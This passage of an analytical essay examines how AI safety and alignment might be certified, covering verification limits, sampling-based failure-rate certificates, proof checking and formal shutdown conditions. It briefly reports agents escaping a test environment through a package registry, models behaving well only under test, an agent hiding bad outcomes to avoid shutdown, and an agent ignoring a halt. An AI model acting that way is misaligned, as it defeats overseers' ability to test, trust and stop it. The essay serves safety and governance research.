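Agarwal illustrates the problem with systems that differ only in a threshold, θ. Suppose, for example, that each request has a danger score between 0 and 1, that a system refuses any request scoring θ or more, and that the specification requires it to refuse any request scoring 0.05 or more. A system with a θ of 0.04 complies, but one with a θ of 0.06 does not, because it accepts a request that scores 0.05. If a tester submits requests scoring 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, both systems refuse all nine.

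Any *n* test points divide the range from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps, at least one of which is 1/(*n* + 1) wide or wider. If the required limit lies in the middle of that gap, a sound tool has to reject every θ in the gap, including the half that comply, because they all produce the same answers. It therefore wrongly rejects systems across at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) of the range. More testing reduces this minimum, from one twentieth with nine test points to one two-thousandth with 999, but never brings it to zero.

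This bound holds only if the tester chooses the points without knowing where the limit lies. A tester who had read the specification could submit one request scoring exactly 0.05, and the answer would show whether the system complies. But this works only because the tester knows that the system refuses everything above a single threshold. If the system might behave in any way between the test points, a sound tool that checks only outputs could never pass any system. How much a test can establish therefore depends heavily on what the tester knows about how the system is built.

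### The three-way conflict and Agarwal's experiment

Each theorem separately implies that no tool can be sound, complete and tractable at once. The first depends on the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, and the second depends on the tool having access only to outputs. A tool can have any two of these properties. Exact tools such as Reluplex are sound and complete but can be extremely slow. Tools that calculate cautious bounds are sound and fast but reject some good systems. A score from a model trained on human ratings is fast to compute, and every system that reaches the required score passes, but the score may not reflect alignment. Agarwal puts current alignment evaluations in this last group.

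The proof of the second theorem has a gap, however. Agarwal defines a verification procedure as receiving the system itself, which would include its weights, but the proof gives the procedure only the answers to its queries. A tool with white-box access can cover infinitely many inputs in one calculation, as the toy network in the previous section showed, so only the first theorem applies to such a tool.

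Agarwal's experiment used a tool of this kind. The network had two inputs, 32 internal nodes and one output, and the requirement was an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lay between 0.5 and 1. The tool used interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and upper bound for each number in the network, layer by layer. The resulting range always contains the true values, so the tool is sound, but the range can be much too wide. Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 1, one node passes on *x*, another passes on 1 − *x*, and the output is their sum, which is always 1. The tool ignores that both nodes depend on the same *x*, so it calculates a range from 0 to 2 and cannot confirm that the output is at least 0.5. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining neural networks' decisions, notes that exact solvers avoid this weakness.

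Agarwal applied the tool to ten nested boxes within the required region. It certified boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the region and gave no verdict on those covering 64 per cent or more. For the whole region it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002, far below the required 0.5. Agarwal sees this as confirming that a sound and fast tool must be incomplete.

The experiment would confirm this only if the network met the requirement, and a reported accuracy of 95 per cent on a grid of points does not establish that. If even one of the errors lies inside the region, the network violates the requirement, and the tool correctly withheld the full certificate. If all the errors lie outside it, the tool's bounds may have been too loose, causing it to reject a network that meets the requirement. A computer could have checked this exactly in well under a second. Each of the 32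 nodes switches on or off along a straight line across the plane of possible inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear within each piece, so its lowest value is at a corner, and the computer need only check the corners. The experiment shows how quickly interval bounds can loosen, but it is poor evidence for a general limit.

### Finite machines and systems built for proof

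A deployed model accepts inputs of limited length and stores numbers with limited precision, so in principle someone could check every case. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain that this rarely helps because a machine with *n* bits of memory has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, and real machines have billions of bits. Limiting how long a program may run does not make checking fast either. Suppose programs may run for an hour, and a checker always predicts within a minute whether a program will open the safe during that hour. A program could run the checker on itself, open the safe if the checker predicts that it won't, and otherwise do nothing, so the prediction would be wrong either way. Pérez-Acle uses this argument to prove that a checker that is never wrong must sometimes take about as long as the program it is checking.

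The question becomes answerable under certain limits. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that simulation can check any fixed number of steps, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a fast randomized check over a limited horizon. But *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) finds that several limits must hold at once, and that lifting any one of them makes agent safety undecidable again.

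A simpler option is for a regulator to refuse any system that arrives without a proof of safety. As Kang and Kim stress, undecidability rules out a single method that sorts all programs correctly, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. The usual technique is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, remains true after every step and excludes a violation. Suppose an agent's purchasing program starts with £100 and refuses any purchase that costs more than the remaining balance. "The balance is not below zero" is true at the start, and no purchase can make it false. The agent therefore cannot overspend, regardless of the number or order of purchases it attempts.

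Pérez-Acle describes the regulator's task in similar terms. The regulator needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, but the list may leave out other safe programs. The eBPF verifier already works this way, admitting an extension to an operating system's core only if it can prove the extension safe. This approach can exclude many safe programs. Among small artificial models, Pérez-Acle's simplest list for safety admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones with three internal states and only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

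Ordinary programs seldom cause the trouble the theorems describe. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a 128-step test missed none of the unsafe programs the study could identify. The hard cases are programs designed to defeat the checker. The result is only partly reassuring for AI, because a model that recognises tests and changes its behaviour is more like those programs than like random ones.

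Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building systems so that their alignment can be proved. They start with components that provably stop and meet the objective, and combine them only in ways that preserve both properties. A simple version adds a judge, a program that checks each output before release and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. Every released output then satisfies the judge, whatever the underlying network computes. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. Running a model repeatedly, as an agent does, can also break the guarantee, because the judge assesses single outputs and the loop may never end. They suggest a counter that forces the loop to stop.

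Melo and colleagues overstate the effect of guaranteed stopping when they write that it makes other properties decidable too. For example, a program could receive a number *n*, run P for *n* steps and open the safe if P has stopped by then. This program always stops, but it keeps the safe shut for every *n* only if P never stops, so checking that it does would require solving the halting problem. Decidability also requires limits on the inputs, as in the paper's example of a network with fixed-length inputs.

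In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects to the proposal on other grounds. Checking even one finite system can be PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. A system that rewrites itself might turn into any of infinitely many finite systems, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. These results count against a permanent certificate, but they do not rule out one that covers a single version and lapses when the system changes, provided that the new version does not act until it has its own certificate.

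Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor able to check a general AI would have to be equally general, and therefore equally hard to certify. This would be a serious problem if the supervisor had to work out on its own whether the system was safe. But if the developer supplies a proof that the system is safe, a small program can check that proof even if it couldn't have found it.

The impossibility theorems do not rule out all certification. A regulator can require a proof before issuing a certificate, and this rule is sound, and feasible if the proofs are short enough to check. But applied to alignment as a whole, it would currently exclude every large language model, because nobody has such a proof or even an agreed specification to prove. The rule could still admit narrower claims, such as one about the halt-order gate.

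Gerrit Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that worst-case analysis is appropriate when people ask for general guarantees. Großmann also raises objections that would apply even if a system's alignment could be perfectly proved. If nobody fixes the target in advance, people can call almost any harmful result misaligned afterwards. Systems that are acceptable separately may also behave worse together. In one study Großmann cites, organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, even though their developers had trained the underlying models on the same written principles. Großmann concedes that such studies do not establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Even so, a certificate for one agent gives little assurance about a group of them working together.

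### What an honest certificate would state

Agarwal proposes that every safety claim should state which of soundness, completeness and tractability it gives up, what the remaining guarantee covers, and what falls outside it. By this standard, OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content accurately reported results on an internal test set, but guaranteed nothing about the model's behaviour outside that set. A certificate based on such tests should give the failure rate, the confidence level and how the tester chose the inputs. A certificate based on proof should identify the exact property, the version of the system and the operating domain, including how long a run may last.

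It should also list its trusted base. Kang and Kim include in this a sound checking program, a specification that captures what people meant, a consistent mathematical theory behind the proof, and a system that, in use, cannot do anything the mathematical model leaves out. The last condition failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They got out through a software package registry. The tests of the environment had treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim note that a proof based on the same assumption about the registry would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

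Pérez-Acle recommends wording the requirement as something the system visibly does, such as publishing a signed record before it acts, because a finite record can confirm it. Such a record can't confirm that a system will "never" do something or will "eventually" respond to everyone, so to support those claims a certifying body needs a proof about the particular system, a control that blocks the forbidden action, or a time limit. If the body turns a system down, it should say whether it found a violation or merely received no adequate proof.

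Such a certificate for the halt order would state only the 55-second limit on output for a named version of the agent in a named data centre, without using the word "aligned". It would also identify the proof, the program that checked it, and the proof's assumptions and exclusions.

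## A proposed certificate with a public failure rate

When nobody can prove that a system meets a requirement, a certificate can still state how often the system fails. *Bounding the Black Box*, by Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposes such a scheme. A public authority sets an acceptable failure rate, and a tester then uses sampling to estimate whether the system stays below it. The tester needs only black-box access, so the method can cover networks that are too large for exact verification tools or whose developers keep the weights secret.

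### Setting the limit

Before testing starts, the authority fixes the acceptable failure rate, δ, and the operating domain. Levy and Perl describe the domain by the disturbances the system must tolerate, such as sensor noise or a differently worded request. They want regulators and developers to define the domain together, because it depends on how people will use the system.

The proposal treats the choice of δ, the maximum acceptable failure rate, as a value judgement that engineers cannot make alone, and compares it to setting a speed limit. A speed limit reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in exchange for mobility, though obeying it does not make a driver safe. The authority publishes δ with its reasons, and a system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ. After a major update, the tester draws new samples and applies the same δ.

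### From one image to a whole category

The testing uses RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), a method from Levy and Katz (2021). It starts from an image that a network classifies correctly and estimates how often small random changes would make the network choose a wrong label with high confidence. Low-confidence mistakes do not count, because Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator about them.

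RoMA makes perhaps 1,000 copies of the image and changes the pixels of each copy by small random amounts. It runs each copy through the network and records the highest confidence score that any wrong label receives. A copy counts as a failure if this score exceeds a threshold, for instance 60 per cent.

Levy and Katz considered failures too rare to count in practice, so RoMA fits a normal distribution to the scores and calculates how much of the curve lies beyond the threshold. In one example with 10,000 copies, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, which put the threshold of 0.6 about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Roughly 4 per cent of a normal curve lies beyond that point, so the image received a robustness score of 95.91 per cent.

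This calculation works only if the scores are normally distributed. RoMA checks this with the Anderson-Darling test, which compares the scores with a normal curve and gives extra weight to the extremes. If the scores fail, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score *x* with (*x*<sup>λ</sup> − 1)/λ, or with its logarithm if λ is zero. Software chooses the λ that brings the scores closest to a normal curve. RoMA then repeats the test and gives no answer if the scores fail again. Fewer than 13 per cent of 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. After it, RoMA gave an answer in 82 per cent of cases in one experiment and 90 per cent in another.

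Levy and Katz overstate the normality test when they write that it guarantees the soundness of the scores. The test can detect departures from the normal curve among the sampled scores, but it cannot show that the curve continues beyond them. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores usually lies a little more than three standard deviations above the mean, while a failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to six standard deviations. Suppose that one altered copy in a million receives a wrong label with 90 per cent confidence because of a quirk that no other copy shares. A sample of 1,000 would miss that copy 99.9 per cent of the time, and the scores it did contain would look normal. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that an unsafe system could be certified as a result.

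*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the method from single images to whole categories, such as ships. The tool draws images from a category, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the likely error in the average. For *n* independent values that lie within a range of width *w*, the chance that their average exceeds the true mean by *t* or more is at most exp(−2*nt*²/*w*²).

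The researchers tested gRoMA on an image classifier with about 800,000 weights, using 100 images for each of ten categories. Scores ran from 99.52 per cent for cats and ships to 99.91 per cent for aircraft. They calculated that the chance of an error larger than five percentage points was below 0.16 per cent in every category. That figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality and depends on *w*, the width of the range the scores can fall in. A robustness score can be anything from 0 to 1, and with a width of 1 the upper limit on that chance is exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent, so 100 images guarantee very little. The researchers used a narrower range, five standard deviations either side of the mean, which they estimated from the scores themselves. The inequality requires a range that no score can fall outside, and a few images with very low scores could fall outside an estimated one.

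The failure rate also depends on the choice of images. All the aircraft images showed one type, the Airbus A320-200, which was in the training data too. gRoMA skips any image that the network mislabels before it is disturbed, so the failure rate excludes ordinary errors. This classifier mislabelled 6.3 per cent of its ordinary test images.

### Checking the estimates against exact counts

Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1 per cent of the exact failure rates of 300-node ACAS Xu networks in under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. They cite *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which contains no such comparison. Exact counting had not finished on any of the five ACAS Xu networks after 24 hours, so there were no exact rates to compare with RoMA's estimates. The 16 minutes is the upper limit of RoMA's running time on these networks.

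The accuracy figure comes from six small artificial networks on which exact counting did finish.

| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Time for exact count | Time for RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% | 2,636 seconds | 467 seconds |
| 20.88% | 20.76% | 794 seconds | 487 seconds |
| 50.33% | 50.48% | 3,696 seconds | 486 seconds |
| 55.44% | 54.44% | 374 seconds | 458 seconds |
| 68.20% | 67.94% | 211 seconds | 466 seconds |
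| 95.35% | 95.41% | 3,561 seconds | 444 seconds |

These are good estimates for a tool that works only from outputs. But every network in the table fails at least a tenth of the time, so no authority would certify any of them. An error of one percentage point is ten million times as large as a limit of one in a billion. RoMA also underestimated the failure rate in four of the six cases, which is the dangerous kind of error for a certificate.

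The same study applied RoMA to two versions of a 110-million-weight language model that labels sentences as positive or negative. When the researchers replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82 per cent of sentences with one version and 75 per cent with the other. Typing errors produced scores that failed the normality test even after transformation, but RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact figures, which the researchers found by trying every one-character replacement.

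When the scores are not normal, Levy and Perl suggest either trying every input, which is rarely feasible, or narrowing the operating domain until the scores become normal. Narrowing would make the certificate's coverage depend on what the tool requires, and it could exclude inputs that users will still enter, such as those with typing errors.

### A braking system with no measured result

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. They set δ at one in a billion per operating hour, aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. They divide this total among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. For example, if glare affected a tenth of driving time, a failure rate of two in a billion during glare would use up a fifth of the total. A tester would run gRoMA on images of pedestrians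 and pass the system if the upper bound stayed within δ.

The example contains no trained network, sample size or measured failure rate, although Levy and Perl present it as a demonstration that the procedure ends in a definite pass or fail. It also compares δ, a rate per hour, with the rate per image that gRoMA produces. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If the network failed on one image in a billion, and failures were independent, there would be about 3.6 failures per 100,000 hours, which is 36,000 times the limit. To meet the hourly limit, the network could fail on no more than about 2.8 × 10<sup>−14</sup> of its images.

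Even this conversion is crude. A scratch affects many images in a row, so failures would cluster, and a single missed image may be harmless if the network recognises the pedestrian a tenth of a second later. The authority would need a model of how the braking software combines successive images, and the example does not include one.

### How many tests a limit requires

A tester who counts failures can avoid RoMA's assumption about the normal curve. The table shows how many independent tests with no failures would support each limit with 99 per cent confidence.

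| Limit (δ) | Direct calculation | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| One in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

The direct calculation uses the same method as the halt-order example, but with 99 per cent confidence instead of 95. The Hoeffding figures come from setting exp(−2*n*δ²) to 0.01. They grow with the square of 1/δ because the inequality also covers quantities that vary widely, so it does not make use of the fact that failures are rare. A simulator that ran a million tests a second would complete 4.6 billion in 77 minutes, but would need about 73,000 years for 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Levy and Perl propose Hoeffding's inequality for the one-in-a-billion case and note that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give it.

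*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, described this problem in conventional software. It considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy on test would take more than a million years, on average, to fail once, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years. Engineers could not avoid such long tests by repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement. For one program, the paper calculated that the 23rd and last necessary repair would alone require 340,000 years of testing. It found an exception for systems that seldom receive an input and are quick to test. If an input arrived once a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A halt order is closer to this case than a flight control system is, because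 operators rarely give one.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how much confidence a faultless test record justifies when nothing else is known about a system. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. An even chance of a billion further hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first. Strong prior confidence would shorten the test, but it needs a scientific basis, and a good record with similar products provides little. By their formula, a development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten has only an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time.

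Computers have since become fast enough to run enormous numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that testing is then limited by the test equipment, including the program that judges whether each answer is right. If that program cannot recognise a particular kind of failure, even a billion passes are little evidence that the system is free of it.

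### Counting failures of alignment

Levy and Perl do not claim that their method can certify alignment, and they list the governance of general-purpose models among the problems it leaves open. Anyone extending the method to alignment would first need to define a failure that can be counted. A late stop is easy to recognise, but reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether an agent has failed if, when asked to make a program pass its tests, it deletes a test that it judges to be mistaken. The measured failure rate might then depend more on the instructions given to reviewers than on the agent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that a numerical threshold like aviation's is not well defined for alignment, which lacks accident statistics, clearly defined ways of failing and stable conditions.

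*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) works around the lack of a single definition of failure by using a large collection of proxies, measurable stand-ins that each have their own pass mark. A tester draws proxies at random, tries the system on fresh examples of each, and accepts it only if it passes them all. Halving the share of proxies that the system may fail by more than a set margin doubles the number of examples required, and halving the margin quadruples it. However, the guarantee covers only the collection the tester drew from, so someone still has to decide whether that collection represents what people want.

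The inputs are another difficulty. A tester can measure how much a picture has changed, but the size of a change to a sentence is a poor guide to its importance, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning. Use also changes as people find new tasks for an agent and developers connect it to new tools, so a sample that represented real use in March may not do so in October.

The certificate can also be wrong if the system recognises the test. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one real task in 100 but recognises every test and behaves well in it. After 4,603 clean runs, the tester would certify a failure rate below one in 1,000, a tenth of the true figure, and more runs would not correct the error. RoMA treats failures as accidents, and Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from its scope. A model that behaves differently under test breaks the same assumption without any outside attacker.

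### Valid-looking certificates for failing systems

The sample sizes above also assume that the tests are independent. Suppose 4,600 test prompts consist of 46 originals, each reworded 100 times, and the system handles all versions of a prompt the same way. The tester then has only 46 independent results. If all are passes, they support the claim that the failure rate is below 9.5 per cent, not below 0.1 per cent.

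*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, identifies a less visible source of dependence. Developers often rely on inferred feedback or another model's judgements because people cannot review every answer. The resulting data can violate the certificate's assumptions, so a system can appear certified while still breaking its safety constraints. The paper derives conditions under which a certificate becomes valid again, and an authority could in principle require developers to meet them.

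A certificate can also be correct but concern the wrong property. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, studied decoders that use the brain's electrical signals to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. The certificate was a mathematical bound, not a statistical estimate. It limited how far a decoder's output could move when its input changed by a given amount, and it held for all nine people in the data at every size of change. Yet under the most damaging change of size 0.25 that a program could find, the main decoder's accuracy fell from 59.4 to 33.7 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

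The output had stayed within the bound but had moved far enough to change the answer. Bindra also applied a stricter check, which passes an example only if the bound is too small for the answer to change. None of the examples passed. The mathematics was therefore sound, and a regulator who had asked for the stricter property would not have been misled.

### The case for a public limit

The strength of Levy and Perl's proposal is that δ is chosen publicly, which does not depend on RoMA. Anyone who releases an AI system accepts some rate of failure, usually without stating it. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no figure. Under the proposal, an authority would have to name a figure and defend it, and the people affected could contest it. Anyone with access to the system and the sampling protocol could then test whether the system fails more often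 than the certificate allows. A description of a company's risk management contains no comparable claim for them to refute.

Littlewood and Strigini support part of this argument. They think that when engineers cannot demonstrate the reliability a regulator wants, it is better to set a less demanding target openly, as a social and political decision about risk, than to claim more than the evidence supports. Choosing the target would be harder for AI than for aircraft, because aircraft regulators could work from accident records. Levy and Perl concede that many uses of AI have neither such a record nor a settled public view of what is acceptable. They call for public deliberation to form such a view, and found that no major jurisdiction had begun.

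The authority would also have to control the testing. Levy and Perl let the developer run the tests, retrain a system that fails and test it again. At a 99 per cent confidence level, a system whose failure rate is just above the limit has nearly a 1 per cent chance of passing. If the developer submits 20 versions, none better than the last, the chance that at least one passes is about 18 per cent. A developer who knows the test inputs could also train the system on them.

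An independent verifying body could prevent both problems by drawing fresh, secret inputs and setting a stricter confidence level for repeated attempts. For a modest limit, such as one late stop in 1,000, the testing need not take long. If each trial of a halt order took a minute, 100 machines could run the required 4,603 trials in less than an hour.

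## Proposals to prove AI systems safe and check the proof with a small program

A certificate based on sampling cannot cover inputs the tester did not draw. Some researchers instead want developers to supply a proof that covers every permitted input, and they expect AI systems to write most of these proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave such proposals a common name and structure. It compares today's AI testing with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the rate fell below 0.4 per cent a decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

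### A world model, a specification and a verifying tool

A "guaranteed safe" AI system has a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is correct, the verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that the system does not.

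The ACAS Xu proofs covered the networks' advice but not how the aircraft moved afterward, because they had no world model. With a model of every movement the aircraft could make, an engineer could write the requirement as "the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other" and try to prove it.

For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that covers the car's own parts, other road users, the road layout and the weather. Engineers would write some of it by hand and learn the rest from data. The specification would be a ranked list of driving rules. While the car is moving, a monitor would check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they fail, a simpler backup system would take over and follow a shorter list of core rules, so the car itself would enforce the certificate's operating domain.

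The proposal grades each component. The levels for verification tools run from 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to 10, which produces a proof short enough for people to read. Improvised testing is level 1 and a standard test suite is level 2. Dalrymple and colleagues accept only level 8 and above as a strong guarantee. The levels for specifications run from 0, for no specification, to 7, for one that encodes everything people might want in every context. The halt-order proof would reach level 9 for verification but only level 3 for its specification, which is the level for hand-written rules about limited properties.

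The AI system itself can remain a black box if a proof about its outputs, or about the conventional software around it, shows that the specification is met.

### Separating the search for a proof from the check

A proof that takes years to find can still be checked mechanically. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, which relies on this to protect computers that run programs from unknown suppliers. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's checker reads the program, derives from it the conditions that must hold for the program to obey the policy, and confirms that the proof establishes them, so a proof written for some other program fails. The owner does not have to trust the supplier, who might be careless or hostile, or might be an AI system.

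Suppose a developer asks an AI system to write the gate from the halt-order example and to prove that no output appears more than 60 seconds after an order. The AI system returns the code with the invariant that the latest permission is at most 30 seconds old whenever the gate lets the model start producing output. The checker confirms that every path to the model first compares the permission's age with 30 seconds, and that the gate refuses the request if it gets no reply. The 55-second limit calculated earlier then follows.

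If the AI system had let the gate rely on a permission for 40 seconds, perhaps to make research jobs run faster, the limit would have risen to 65 seconds. The checker would then have rejected the code, whether the change was a mistake or sabotage.

David Dalrymple and colleagues write that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so people need not understand the system or the proof. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple added that a proof requirement is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because code that handles only the tested cases would fail the proof requirement.

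### What remains in the trusted base

A certifying body that accepts proofs in this form can check its software by examining the few hundred lines of code that check a proof. It can ignore the huge program that found the proof, which aviation authorities would otherwise have to qualify. But several other things also have to be right.

Proof checkers have had errors too. The developers of Coq, a widely used proof assistant now called Rocq, keep a public list of critical bugs in its proof checker, some of which made it possible to prove false statements. Mathematicians rarely run into such bugs by accident, but an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof might find one and use it. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) suggests verifying proof checkers because their soundness matters more once AI systems generate proofs in bulk. A certifying body could also require two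 checkers written by different teams to accept the same proof.

Hardware is another weak point. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the chips they run on. One response is to build systems up from simple sensors, memory and processors that reveal any tampering and each come with their own physics-based proof.

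Someone then has to confirm that the proof applies to the system in use. If a certifying body approves a gate that relies on a permission for 30 seconds, and an operator installs an older version that relies on it for 90, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to the installed version. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann treats this as an open problem for any regulator that receives a proof from a company.

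Developers can shrink the trusted base by proving more of the system correct. If the gate's proof is about its source code, the trusted base includes the compiler that translates the code for the machine, since a faulty translation could drop the comparison with 30 seconds. A developer can remove the compiler from the trusted base by proving it correct too. The outermost specification can't be removed this way, because there is no further specification to check it against. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the search for proofs, and wants tools that help people audit them, for instance by producing surprising cases that a draft specification would allow.

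### Cheaper proofs and a change of plan at ARIA

Until recently, proof was too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system core whose verification took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or some 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because the effort has tended to grow faster than the code. Projects that were funded got good results. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, a US defence research programme called HACMS built verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, that expert attackers could not break.

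AI systems have since begun to do the laborious work of writing proofs. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, for which models had to write the code and the proof. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. Early in 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, in the proof language Lean. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

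That theorem is useful, but a compression program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it, so much depends on the specification. The effort needed to produce a proof has fallen much faster than the effort needed to decide what to prove.

This shift has changed the largest public programme in the field. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI in 2024 with Dalrymple as director and now backs it with £59 million. ARIA originally planned to run advanced AI behind a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI's decisions through only with a proof that they met a safety specification. It hoped to demonstrate this in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials, and to build international agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

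In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for a team that would have developed the programme's machine-learning side. Dalrymple explained that ordinary commercial models were likely to acquire the necessary skills soon, and that the agency would probably have rejected all the applicants. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing, storing and checking proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives another reason for the change, which is that progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might withhold high-risk AI from general release. ARIA dropped the next round of industrial applications and moved the programme's focus to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, wrote in the revised plan of May 2026 that timely agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

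By late 2026 the programme had produced theory, models of particular applications and tools still under development, but no gatekeeper for a leading AI system. ARIA lists 22 theory projects. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. Eight new projects, which share £22 million, are testing whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android phones. The programme is due to end in December 2027.

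The new plan is more achievable, but a proof about a firewall covers only something an AI system has made, whereas a gatekeeper would have limited what the system does. The proof holds whether or not the system that wrote the firewall is aligned, but it gives no assurance about what else that system does.

### Formal conditions for accepting shutdown

A proof about alignment needs a formal statement of alignment, or of part of it. *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as probably the closest existing theory. In that model, a person and an AI system share one goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the AI system has a reason to watch and listen. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) point out that such a system may ignore instructions if the person makes mistakes or if it starts with wrong assumptions about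 what people want. They define a narrower property, shutdown instructability, which has three parts.

- Obedience: P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. Here *H* = 0 means that the person requests shutdown, and *S* = 0 means that the agent and everything it has started shut down. The "do" means that the request has this effect however it comes about, even in situations where the person would not normally make it.
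- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue would be worse for them than stopping it.
- Caution: E[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub>] ≥ 0. The person's expected utility if the agent shuts down is no lower than zero, which stands for an acceptable outcome.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with all three properties is beneficial, meaning that the person's expected utility is at least zero. Whenever stopping would be better than continuing, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent had always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping would give an expected utility of at least zero.

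Suppose stopping an agent is worth 0, and letting it continue is equally likely to be worth +10 or −30. A vigilant person stops an obedient agent in the bad case, so the average outcome is +5. If the agent hides the bad case, the person never asks it to stop and the average is −10, even though the agent would have obeyed.

The caution condition prevents an agent from making itself indispensable, for example by becoming the only system able to run a hospital's pumps, and so leaving a vigilant person no reason to switch it off. The definition still allows other kinds of manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power. All three conditions can hold in this case because the user is better off on balance.

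A certifying body could use very different evidence for each condition. The gate's proof only partly supports obedience, because the definition also requires every program the agent has launched to stop. The agent that left a file transfer running would not meet it. A statistical test could not establish obedience either, since no number of successful halts proves that the probability of halting is exactly 1.

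Vigilance has to be tested empirically, in people as much as in software. The long delay in OpenAI's September incident came before anyone gave the order, so a perfect gate would not have shortened it. A certifying body would have to test whether operators notice trouble in realistic conditions, including when the agent's reports are misleading. Caution depends on the task, since an agent that stops within 60 seconds may leave a database half moved. The body would therefore need evidence about what happens when someone interrupts each kind of work.

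Because the definition includes the person, a certificate would cover an agent together with its operators, and a change of operators, such as a new night shift, could invalidate it.

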